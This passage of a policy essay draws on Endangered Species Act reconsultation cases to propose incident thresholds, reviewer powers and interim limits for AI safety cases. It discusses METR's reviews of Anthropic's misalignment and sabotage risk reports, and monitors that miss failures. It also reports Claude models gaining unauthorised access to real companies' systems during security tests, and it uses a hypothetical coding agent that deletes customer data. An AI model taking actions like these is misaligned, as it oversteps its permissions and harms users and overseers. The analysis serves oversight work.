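The agencies were also slow. The record-low survey seems to have come out in December 2004, but the Service did not discuss it in its opinion two months later. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the federal project, did not ask to reopen the consultation because of the decline until July 2006, about 19 months after the survey came out. Smelt live for only one or two years, so most of the fish in that survey were probably dead before the agencies began to reconsider the plan.

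The Service's replacement opinion was much more specific, as *Consolidated Delta Smelt Cases* describes. One of its measures limited the flow in two channels near the pumps to between −1,250 and −5,000 cubic feet per second, where negative numbers mean the water flows backwards towards the pumps. The limit could take effect when the water reached 12°C or when a survey found a female that had finished spawning. It ended on June 30 or when the water at one site reached 25°C. Officials could still adjust the flow within the range, but holding a meeting did not satisfy the rule.

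### Decline triggers on the Columbia River

Federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers harm migrating salmon and steelhead, a trout that spends part of its life at sea. NOAA Fisheries (2009), also known as NMFS, designed two alarms for these fish, an early-warning indicator and a significant-decline trigger. When the early-warning indicator is reached, officials pay more attention to the species, begin preparing emergency measures, and assess whether the significant-decline trigger is likely to be reached within one or two years. If that trigger is reached, they take "rapid response actions" and may begin a new consultation.

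Yakama Nation Fisheries (2024), part of a tribal government in Washington State, explains that one of the triggers compares recent numbers of wild adult fish with those in a base period. The trigger fires if the average for the last four years is in the lower half of the averages from the base period and the trend over the last five years is among the steepest 10% of declines. The rule is clear enough for outsiders to check, and the Yakama Nation recalculated the triggers itself for several stocks, using data up to 2024.

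A decline in wild Snake River steelhead triggered an early warning in 2019, The Lewiston Tribune (2019) reported. Opponents of the Idaho forest project had cited much the same decline. Ritchie Graves, who oversaw fish passage at the dams for NOAA, compared the warning to a car's check-engine light.

Officials then had three months to study the steep decline and decide whether it was likely to continue, according to The Spokesman-Review. Graves said the alarm might partly reflect "math and timing", since it measured the steepness of the decline and the triggers based only on low numbers had not fired. The second alarm, which had not fired either, would have required officials to consider emergency measures, including breaching four dams as a last resort, according to a copy of the Tribune's article posted by the campaign group Save Our Wild Salmon.

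A study is a reasonable response to a first alarm if it has a deadline and the next alarm requires more than a study. A duty to "consider" measures is weaker than it sounds, and a second alarm that imposes only that duty is open to the same objection as the smelt matrix.

Graves was right that a trend can mislead, but a trend can also make things look better than they are. Suppose 45,000, 30,000, 20,000, 12,000 and 8,000 fish return over five years. A straight line fitted to those numbers falls by 9,200 fish a year. If the run then stays at 8,000, a line fitted to the latest five years falls by only 5,600 a year after one more season and is flat after four. A trigger based only on the trend would stop firing even though the fish had not recovered. For the same reason, an AI lab should compare its incident counts with the approved baseline as well as with recent months.

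Protected salmon and steelhead in the Columbia basin remain scarce, and opponents have repeatedly sued over the plans for the dams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Columbia River System Operations and the Future of the Lower Snake River*. The lawsuits show that the triggers did not end the dispute over how much the agencies should do. The scarcity of fish doesn't prove that the triggers failed, because detecting a decline doesn't reverse it and the fish face other threats.

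### Owl surveys that did not happen

The smelt and salmon agencies had data, but the agencies responsible for the Mexican spotted owl did not know whether its numbers were rising or falling. The Forest Service had committed to monitoring the owl's population while it managed timber in the owl's habitat in the Southwest, but it did not do so for about two decades. In *WildEarth Guardians v. US Fish and Wildlife Service* (2019), the federal district court in Arizona halted timber management in six national forests until the agencies consulted again. The court later relaxed the order, and a 2020 settlement included annual monitoring.

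This is more basic than the failure of the smelt matrix, because a threshold can't be triggered without a measurement to compare with it. It also gives an agency an incentive not to monitor. If the Forest Service had counted the owls and found a steep decline, it would have had to respond, but not counting them allowed the work to continue for years.

The rule suggested earlier for skipped tests would remove that incentive if it also covered incident counts. If the lab hasn't produced its count by the deadline, the threshold should be treated as exceeded under the approval until the lab produces the count.

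### Why duck hunting rules worked better

The best-known success is the programme that sets duck hunting rules in the United States. Since 1995, officials have used several competing models of the duck population to help set each year's rules. After each season they compare the models' predictions with what happened, and give more weight to the models that predicted well.

In a simplified version with two models, hunting deaths add to natural deaths in the first. In the other, they partly replace natural deaths because the surviving ducks have less competition for food. Officials start by giving each model a 50% chance of being right. If the next count is three times as likely under the first model as under the second, the first model's probability rises to 75%. After another such year it rises to 90%, and officials base the next hunting rules mainly on that model.

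Johnson and Pine describe the programme as a sustained and well-documented example of learning. Johnson has published research on it for years, so this is partly an insider's judgement, but Westgate and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The programme was the longest-running project on their final list, at 25 years, and one of the few to meet all six of their criteria. It had the advantage that the same decision came up every year, officials controlled the hunting rules, and each new count affected the next decision without anyone having to argue for a review.

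Even so, the programme spent years aiming for the largest harvest the ducks could sustain before managers realised that this was a poor measure of what people wanted. They wanted hunters to take part and enjoy it. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings had a similar flaw. Regular monitoring can show whether a lab is meeting its target, but someone also has to check periodically that the target still represents the harm or benefit that matters.

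### The arithmetic of an incident threshold

Suppose a lab expects four serious incidents a quarter, such as cases in which a coding agent deletes a customer's data without permission. The actual number will vary by chance. If the incidents are independent of each other, the probability of exactly *k* incidents in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

Here λ is the expected number of incidents, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The lab wants a threshold that the incident count will rarely reach while λ is still 4 but usually reach if λ doubles to 8.

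| Reopen the case at | Chance of a false alarm each quarter (λ = 4) | Chance of catching a doubled rate each quarter (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 incidents | 21% | 81% |
| 7 incidents | 11% | 69% |
| 8 incidents | 5% | 55% |
| 9 incidents | 2% | 41% |
| 10 incidents | 0.8% | 28% |

A threshold of nine gives a false alarm in only about 2% of quarters, but when the incident rate has doubled, it raises an alarm in only about 41%. If the rate doubled at the start of a six-month approval, there would be a 35% chance that neither quarter reached the threshold. The approval would then expire without an alarm, even though users had suffered twice as many incidents as the safety case allowed for.

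The lab could set two levels, as on the Columbia River, investigating at seven incidents in a quarter and reopening the safety case at nine. It would investigate needlessly in about one in nine quarters, which is tolerable if an investigation takes a few days. If the incident rate doubled, the count would have a 90% chance of reaching seven at least once in two quarters.

The lab could also count more frequent events. If it expected 16 events a quarter, a threshold of 25 would again give a false alarm about 2% of the time, but would catch a doubled rate about 91% of the time. The lab might include near misses, such as when a safeguard blocks the agent's attempt to delete data. It would need evidence that near misses and real incidents tend to rise together, for the same reason that a surrogate in a take statement needs a causal link to the harm.

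A third approach is to let the evidence accumulate, as the duck programme does. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is eight incidents a quarter and a 90% chance that it is four. It then records seven incidents in each of the next three quarters, which is below the threshold of nine each time. But seven incidents are about 2.3 times as likely at the higher rate, so the probability that the rate has doubled rises to 21% after the first quarter, 38% after the second and 59% after the third. Applying the threshold to each quarter separately would ignore most of this evidence.

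All these figures depend on the incidents being independent. If somebody posts a new jailbreak online and 12 people use it over a weekend, the lab has 12 incidents but perhaps only one new weakness. The lab should still count all 12 as harm, and could also keep a separate count of distinct causes.

If the number of customers doubles, the lab should expect eight incidents a quarter even if the model hasn't changed. The lab therefore needs a limit on incidents per million tasks to show whether the model has become less safe, and a limit on total incidents to show whether the public is suffering more harm than the reviewer accepted.

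Some harms are so serious that a single confirmed case should reopen the safety case. Even if the lab sees no cases, the true rate may be above zero, as with pre-release tests. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. Zero failures in 30,000 trials therefore means the true rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, the lab would need three million trials without a failure.

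Few labs could run three million realistic tests before each release, but a popular model may handle that many real requests in a day. Monitoring after release can therefore provide evidence about rare failures that pre-release tests can't, if the monitor detects them. If it catches only half of failures, 30,000 requests with no detected failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 5,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that a monitor that caught every failure would support.

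A change of monitor can hide a real change in the model. If incidents double in the same quarter that the lab installs a cheaper monitor, and the new monitor catches half the share that the old one did, the recorded count stays the same. The lab should regularly plant known failures in the data to measure what share the monitor catches, and correct its counts accordingly.

### The parts of a working threshold

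A threshold needs a measure, a number, a deadline, a required response and money for monitoring. The wildlife cases show how much each of these matters. The last column gives an illustrative rule for the coding agent.

| Part | What the wildlife cases show | Rule for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The catch of smelt could fall because there were fewer smelt left | Confirmed unauthorised deletions of customer data, both in total and per million tasks |
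| Number | Limits based on past catches allowed more harm in some of the worst years | Investigate at seven a quarter; reopen at nine |
| Deadline | The request to reopen the smelt consultation came about 19 months after the record-low survey | Confirm or reject each report within five working days |
| Required response | The smelt matrix required meetings but no protection | At nine, re-evaluation begins within two working days |
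| Money | Lack of resources for monitoring was one of Walters' three main causes of failure | The lab funds the monitoring for as long as any covered version is in use |

The monitoring threshold, like the margin in a pre-release test, depends partly on how much harm the reviewer will accept. If four deleted databases a quarter are already too many, the lab should fix the agent before asking for approval.

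The lab should also act as soon as it confirms the ninth incident. A lab that ships weekly could release a dozen more updates if it waited until the end of the quarter. A count over the previous 90 days, updated daily, would be better than one that resets every quarter, because it would not split a cluster of incidents in late March and early April between two totals. It would also produce more false alarms than the table suggests, because it would be checked against the threshold much more often, so the lab should simulate the rule before choosing a threshold.

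The required response can leave the remedy to judgement. Nine incidents will start a re-evaluation even if staff do not yet know whether they will need to retrain the agent, restrict its tools or restore an older version. The developers near Sacramento likewise knew that they would have to pay a fee before they knew how large it would be.

Funding is the easiest part of adaptive management to promise and to cut. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, gives the example of California's marine reserves. The law required an adaptive approach, and many interested groups helped choose the sites, but there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out whether the reserves worked.

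An AI lab can estimate the cost of monitoring fairly easily. If a person needs two minutes to check a conversation, checking 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. AI graders would greatly reduce that time, though people would still have to check a sample of their work. The lab should include the monitoring budget in its application for a family approval, and the approval should lapse if the lab stops paying for it.

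## Who decides that a case must be reopened

The coding agent's safety case must be reopened after nine confirmed deletions in a quarter, but someone has to confirm them, and a team with a launch next week may prefer to classify the ninth as a user error. A lab could leave the decision to its own staff, give it to the reviewer, let outsiders demand a reopening, or adopt a rule that reopens the case automatically. Wildlife law has used all four approaches to some degree, and in March 2026 a federal court ruled on the reviewer's role.

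### The duty the Services gave up

Section 402.16 used to require the action agency "or the Service" to request a new consultation when one of the four grounds applied. In 2024 the Services deleted "or the Service", so only action agencies now have to make the request. They explained that the duty to consult belongs to the action agency, and that they could still tell an agency when they thought it should reopen consultation. This makes some sense, since the Service doesn't run the dredge and often depends on the agency's own reports to learn how many sturgeon have died.

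Environmental groups challenged this change and five other provisions. ELR's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026) summarises the March 30 decision, in which Judge Tigar of the Northern District of California upheld two of the six provisions and set aside four. According to National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026), the court found that the Services' reasons did not justify abandoning a duty they had imposed on themselves for 25 years. The court restored the old wording.

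This part of the ruling is fairly narrow. The court objected to the explanation, so the Services might be able to drop the duty again if they gave better reasons.

The restored duty also has limits. In the San Diego marsh case, the Service asked to reopen the consultation, the Army Corps of Engineers refused, and only a Sierra Club lawsuit changed the result. A family approval should therefore make the reviewer's request to reopen binding on the lab. It should also give the lab and the reviewer separate duties to act, because if the duty falls on one "or" the other, each can wait for the other to act.

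The court also held that a rule described earlier contradicted the Act. Under that rule, the Service could rely on a protective measure simply because the agency had included it in the proposed action. The law firm Bracewell (2026) explains that the Service may now count a measure only if it is binding on the agency, guaranteed by it or otherwise reasonably certain to happen. Bracewell expects the practical difference to be modest, because agencies may only need to document their commitments better.

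The stricter rule is better for an AI safety case. If a lab says a new monitor will be running by March, the reviewer should not count the monitor unless the lab has funded it and set its release software to block the update if the monitor isn't running.

The ruling may not last. The Services had already proposed another revision of the regulations in November 2025, and the judge refused to put the case on hold while they finished it. The Fish and Wildlife Service paused many consultations after the ruling, resumed them by June under the restored text, and filed an appeal with the Ninth Circuit that was pending in mid-July. Lawyers disagree about whether one district court can cancel a rule nationwide, though Bracewell considers it safer to assume that this one did.

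Some published copies of the regulation are out of date. The eCFR text current to June 9, more than two months after the ruling, still leaves out "or by the Service". A reader who relied on it would conclude that only the action agency has to ask.

### Agencies that certify their own projects

The National Fire Plan rules give the action agency much more power. Its trained staff can decide, without asking the Service to agree, that a project is unlikely to harm a protected species. The Fish and Wildlife Service is itself an eligible agency, so it can both sponsor a project and oversee such decisions.

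In return, the agency accepts training, record-keeping and periodic evaluations. A local office can't start clearing projects until its staff are trained and the agency has notified the Service in writing. The agency remains responsible for every decision. If an evaluation goes badly, the Service can suspend or exclude the office.

In a review of the first year, released in 2008, the Services found that many of the agencies' written assessments did not meet the agreed standards. This suggests that training and written standards are not enough unless somebody checks the work. It doesn't prove that the projects harmed wildlife, because a poor assessment can still reach the right conclusion.

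The number of findings a reviewer checks also matters. If one in ten of a lab team's "routine" findings is wrong, a reviewer who examines five at random has about a 41% chance of catching at least one mistake, while one who examines 30 has about a 96% chance.

A parallel set of rules for pesticides did worse in court. The Services adopted them in 2004, promising they would be "as protective of listed species" as ordinary consultation. In *Washington Toxics Coalition v. Department of the Interior* (2006), a federal court in Seattle struck down the part that let the Environmental Protection Agency decide alone that a pesticide was unlikely to harm a species. The Services' scientists had criticised the agency's methods for assessing pesticides. The court left in place another shortcut, in which the agency drafts the analysis and the Service decides whether to adopt it.

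For a lab's riskier updates, it would suit to have the lab write the first draft and the reviewer make the finding, since the lab knows its model best and can write the draft quickly. Self-certification should be limited to updates for which the reviewer has already tested the lab's method and found it reliable.

### Lawsuits by outsiders

Outsiders brought nearly all the reopening cases described earlier. The Endangered Species Act lets any person sue to stop a violation, including one by a federal agency. The person must first send written notice to the alleged violator and to the government department responsible for the species, then wait 60 days. The court can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, which makes these suits affordable for small groups.

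The notice period gives an agency time to correct the problem without a trial. It can also prompt an agency to act just before a court would have forced it to. The Forest Service reopened the Water Canyon consultation several years into that dispute, only two days before filing its appeal brief.

Citizen suits depend on information that outsiders can get. The salmon triggers on the Columbia River were public, so the Yakama Nation could recalculate them, but nobody outside a lab can count the deletions in its private logs. The person suing must also show a concrete personal injury. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that people who had seen endangered animals' habitats abroad but had no definite plans to return could not sue.

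An AI approval could give outsiders a more modest right. Anyone could send the reviewer evidence that a reopening condition had occurred, such as a jailbreak that others can reproduce, and the reviewer would have to publish a reasoned answer. A deadline of ten working days would be more sensible than sixty days, in which a lab that ships weekly would release eight more updates. The reviewer could reject vague or repeated complaints briefly, so that a large number of them would not stop other work.

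### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can find that a report is significantly redacted, meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust, a separate body that oversees the company, can also ask for a review in other cases.

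The first condition shares a weakness with the capability-based rules described earlier: if Anthropic underestimated the model, the compulsory review would not happen.

Neither a reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Under the policy, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days.

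By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. The reviewer can publish its disagreement but can't delay a release or reopen the assessment. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and hopes to complete it before the board's review in future.

### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. One of the first came close to a family approval. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage and that the same assessment applied to future models within a stated scope.

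METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. A staff survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Under the condition suggested earlier, such a finding would still reopen a safety case, because an important claim had lost its support even though it was probably true.

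The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

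If a reviewer accepts that the risk is low because the model can't do much damage, that conclusion may fail as soon as an update makes the model more capable, even if every safeguard stays in place. A reviewer who accepted the same conclusion because of strong monitoring would expect it to hold for longer.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no reason to ask for a new review.

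Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text.

Later reviewers had better access. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and would get company hardware and a place to work. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

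The first results came on November 5. METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

A family approval has to settle this kind of disagreement in advance. If only the lab can declare the threshold crossed, a reviewer's judgment that it has plausibly been crossed has no effect. If a credible suspicion is enough to start a review, as suggested earlier, METR's finding would reopen the case without anyone having to conclude that the models were dangerous.

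METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR was allowed to describe what was missing. Still, readers must take much of the reasoning on trust, which makes the reviewer's independence more important.

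### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

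Gyges wrote in September, before METR's autumn reviews, which were more critical than one would expect from a captured reviewer. Some evidence also suggests that having to show records to an outsider helps. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The first scan had missed that set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

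METR can embarrass Anthropic but still can't make it reopen a case, so it has less power than the wildlife groups, who could go to court. A contract could partly fix this. The lab could agree that a written finding by the reviewer suspends the family approval, and that the lab can't end the reviewer's access before the approval expires.

### The cost of declaring a trigger

A lab that must take expensive action once a model crosses a threshold has an incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher capability level could require very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. Anthropic argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare the level reached, which could mislead the public about the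 risk. The new policy no longer implies that the company will pause.

A trigger may be honest but useless if the developer loses nothing when it is met. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to others, which a published report is not. On balance they prefer the change, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and the old policy had an escape clause. But they note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

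Events since then support both sides. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its misuse classifiers for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi highlights that Anthropic's report also covers unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company trying to hide bad news would have left these out. But nobody knows what Anthropic would have published under the old policy, and METR's doubts about the early warning threshold suggest that less burdensome triggers don't remove every disagreement about whether one has been met.

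A simple calculation shows why the first consequence of a trigger should be cheap. Suppose a lab cares only about money. Declaring a trigger costs it *C*. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that someone finds out, and it then pays a penalty *P*. The lab will declare the trigger only if

*C* < *q* × *P*

If a re-evaluation costs $200,000 and a company that skips it has a 25% chance of being caught, any penalty above $800,000 makes skipping it more expensive on average. If the trigger also requires a pause that costs $20 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $80 million. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which could be enough in the first case but not the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because real companies also care about their reputations and many of their staff care about safety.

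The calculation supports the rule suggested for the coding agent, under which the ninth deletion triggers a re-evaluation and any expensive restriction waits for the results. The lab would still have some reason to hide the ninth deletion, because it could foresee that the re-evaluation might lead to a restriction. Raising the chance that a hidden deletion is discovered therefore matters as much as lowering the cost of reporting one.

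### Reports from staff and reports to the state

Employees are often the first to know that a condition has been met. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any that the company confirms and that involves a material safety risk. The company promises to protect reporters from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress safety concerns. It also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version misled readers.

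These channels are for breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks a claim in the safety case has become false may have no breach to report. A family approval should let staff report a suspected reopening condition without alleging a breach, and send a copy of the report directly to the reviewer. An annual outside check of Anthropic's procedures would not fill this gap, because the policy limits that check to whether the company followed its process.

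SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. But its definition of an incident covers only very serious events, so nine deleted databases would probably not qualify. The lab therefore needs a separate duty to report smaller failures to the reviewer.

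### Dividing the power

No single holder can be relied on for every kind of problem. An automatic rule can't be talked out of its answer, but it responds only to what the lab measures. The virology fine-tune's unexpected skill would not move a count of deleted databases. The lab's staff see the most and have the strongest reasons to wait. A workable division might look like this:

| Holder | Power to reopen | Safeguard against misuse or neglect |
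|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Reopens at a fixed count, a missed test or a late report | The reviewer, not the product team, settles disputed counts |
| Lab | Must reopen on credible evidence that a claim has failed | Staff can report directly to the reviewer |
| Reviewer | Can reopen by giving written reasons | The lab can appeal, but the case stays open meanwhile |
| Outside party | Can submit evidence and demand an answer | The reviewer must publish its reasons within ten working days |

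Any of the first three could reopen the case alone, but closing it again would require the reviewer's agreement. This will cause some unnecessary reviews, which is acceptable if the first step is short. If every false alarm led to a long automatic shutdown, the lab would soon argue for higher thresholds.

The approval also has to specify who can override a reopening. On March 31, 2026, the day after the California ruling, a committee of senior federal officials known as the "God Squad" exempted all oil and gas exploration and production in the Gulf of Mexico from Section 7. The Act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Secretary Hegseth had made that finding, citing lawsuits that might halt production. According to Bracewell, nobody had used the national security provision before, and opponents quickly challenged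 the exemption in court.

Under the exemption, operators must keep the programme's existing protective measures, such as speed limits for ships, but no longer have to set up the real-time whale tracking that federal reviewers added in 2025. A government might similarly want a lab to keep a model running for defence work after a reviewer has reopened its case. The approval should name the official who can order this, require written reasons and an end date, and keep any safeguard the reviewer has just added unless the order explains why it must be removed.

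## What may continue while a case is being reopened

After a coding agent's ninth deletion reopens the safety case, the agent keeps working. Customers still depend on it, engineers have more updates ready to ship, and the review may take weeks. A family approval therefore has to specify what the lab may do in the meantime. Wildlife law limits what agencies can do during a review, with an exception for emergencies, and courts decide how soon a faulty approval should end.

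### Irreversible steps and emergencies

*Irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1986) bars an agency that has opened or reopened a consultation from committing resources irreversibly if that would rule out a safer alternative. The ban also applies to anyone seeking the agency's permit and lasts until the agency has met Section 7's requirements. An agency reconsidering a dam's site, for example, could keep surveying the valley but could not start pouring concrete.

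Publishing the weights of the version in doubt is the clearest example of a step a lab should not take while the case is being reopened. The lab should also not sign a contract that guarantees a customer that version for two years, or use it to write training data for its successor, because removing the influence of that data later could mean training the successor again.

The rule on irreversible steps keeps alternatives open, but a project can do a lot of harm without closing any of them off. If a supply ship hits a whale, the next ship can still take a safer route. The Act deals with that harm separately, through its ban on unauthorised take. A lab that copied only the rule on irreversible steps could let its agent go on deleting databases throughout the review. The interim terms therefore need their own limit on harm, such as an automatic cut in the agent's permissions after two more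 deletions.

The emergency rule, section 402.05 in the eCFR, covers disasters and similar events, including national defence and security emergencies. If a levee bursts, crews can repair it after only informal consultation, but the agency must begin formal consultation as soon as practicable afterwards. It must then explain what it did, why it couldn't wait and how the work affected protected species.

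### The Gulf of Mexico, 2007 to 2025

An approval can remain in place for years while officials reconsider it, as happened with offshore drilling in the Gulf. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) issued a biological opinion on the federal oil and gas programme there in 2007. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 led federal officials to reopen the consultation behind that opinion the same year, but NMFS did not issue a replacement until 2020. Apart from a temporary ban on deepwater drilling in 2010, the programme continued in the meantime.

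The 2020 opinion concluded that the programme would jeopardise the Rice's whale, a species with perhaps 50 members, and set out measures to prevent that. Environmental groups sued because they thought the opinion still underestimated the danger. In late 2022, while their lawsuit was pending, the two agencies that regulate offshore drilling asked NMFS to reopen the consultation again, partly to update the analysis of oil spills.

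In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the environmental groups. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Memorandum Ruling* (2026), from a later case, quotes the four faults it found:

- NMFS had underestimated the risk and harm of oil spills.
- It had assumed that the Rice's whale and the Gulf sturgeon were as numerous as before the Deepwater Horizon spill, although its own findings indicated otherwise.
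- Its protective measures for the whale dealt with only two of the threats, and it had not explained why that was enough.
- The take statement left out animals harmed by oil spills and used an irrational surrogate for those hit by ships.

The second fault is remarkable because the spill was the reason for the review. NMFS had spent about ten years reconsidering the programme and still used population figures from before the spill. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it reopened a safety case after a serious incident but reused test results from before the incident. The reviewer should first check that the new case takes account of whatever caused the old one to be reopened.

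A court that finds an opinion unlawful can strike it down immediately, strike it down from a later date, or send it back for correction while it stays in force. The Maryland court chose a later date, which ended up being May 21, 2025. *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court wanted to give NMFS time to write a new opinion, because a gap between opinions would have disrupted the industry. NMFS finished the new opinion on May 20.

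NMFS took about ten years to replace its opinion without that deadline and nine months with it. The comparison is a little unfair because by 2024 NMFS could build on its earlier work and on the consultation that had reopened in 2022. But the drilling agencies completed their own assessment only in December 2024, and NMFS issued its opinion about five months later, close to the ordinary timetable of 135 days.

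### Lawsuits from both sides

Both sides challenged the 2025 opinion within hours. Environmental groups returned to the Maryland court, arguing that NMFS had again underestimated the risks, while Louisiana, the American Petroleum Institute and Chevron sued in Louisiana, arguing that NMFS had exaggerated them.

The central question in the Louisiana case was how many whales ships kill. Searchers had recovered seven dead Rice's whales in 23 years, one of them killed by a ship. NMFS assumed that people find only 5% of carcasses, so it multiplied that one death by 20. It then estimated that ships serving the oil industry would kill or seriously injure about nine whales over the next 45 years. A later calculation reduced the figure to six, but NMFS mistakenly kept using nine.

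An expert for the industry pointed out that the same method implied 140 deaths from all causes in those 23 years, in a population of about 50. NMFS replied that its recovery rate was the best available, and that a ship's crew might mistake a whale strike for a big wave. The absence of reported strikes doesn't prove there were none, but an estimate based on one carcass is extremely uncertain. Even if the 5% rate were exactly right, one recovered carcass would be consistent with anything from a single death to about 110.

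In January 2026 Judge Cain ruled for Louisiana and the industry, relying on the earlier decision about lobster fishing and worst-case assumptions. He sent the opinion back for revision but left it in force. The industry had asked for this, with a 12-month deadline, because it would have lost its legal protection if the opinion had been struck down.

The table shows what the drilling programme relied on at each stage.

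| Period | Opinion in force | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 2007 | The Deepwater Horizon spill had reopened the consultation |
| 2020 to August 2024 | 2020 | From late 2022, the drilling agencies wanted a new consultation |
| August 2024 to May 2025 | 2020 | A court had found it unlawful |
| May 2025 to March 2026 | 2025 | From January 2026, another court had found it unlawful for the opposite reason |

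The programme spent only a little over three of the almost 16 years between the spill and the exemption with an opinion that was neither under reconsideration nor condemned by a court. Reopening the case for a family approval must therefore set a time limit on the old approval. Otherwise the lab can carry on under it indefinitely, and will benefit more from a slow review than a quick one.

### The exemption of March 2026

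Defense Secretary Hegseth made the national security finding on March 13, 2026. The God Squad committee unanimously granted the exemption on March 31, after 32 minutes of discussion according to Legal Newsline.

An ordinary exemption is much harder to obtain. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that it requires an application, a public hearing and a report. The committee must find that there is no reasonable alternative and that nobody has made a forbidden irreversible commitment, and it must order measures to reduce the harm. In this case, most members thought Hegseth's finding left them no choice, and the committee believed the usual procedure did not apply.

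The government had a real concern about continuity. If a court had struck down the 2025 opinion, owners of existing platforms would have lost their protection from liability for accidentally harming wildlife, even if they had followed every condition. Hegseth warned that this would disrupt production and endanger critical infrastructure, and said that some military bases get fuel directly from Gulf refineries. Companies also plan offshore projects many years ahead. A sudden halt can itself be dangerous, because crews need ships to maintain a platform even when it isn't producing oil.

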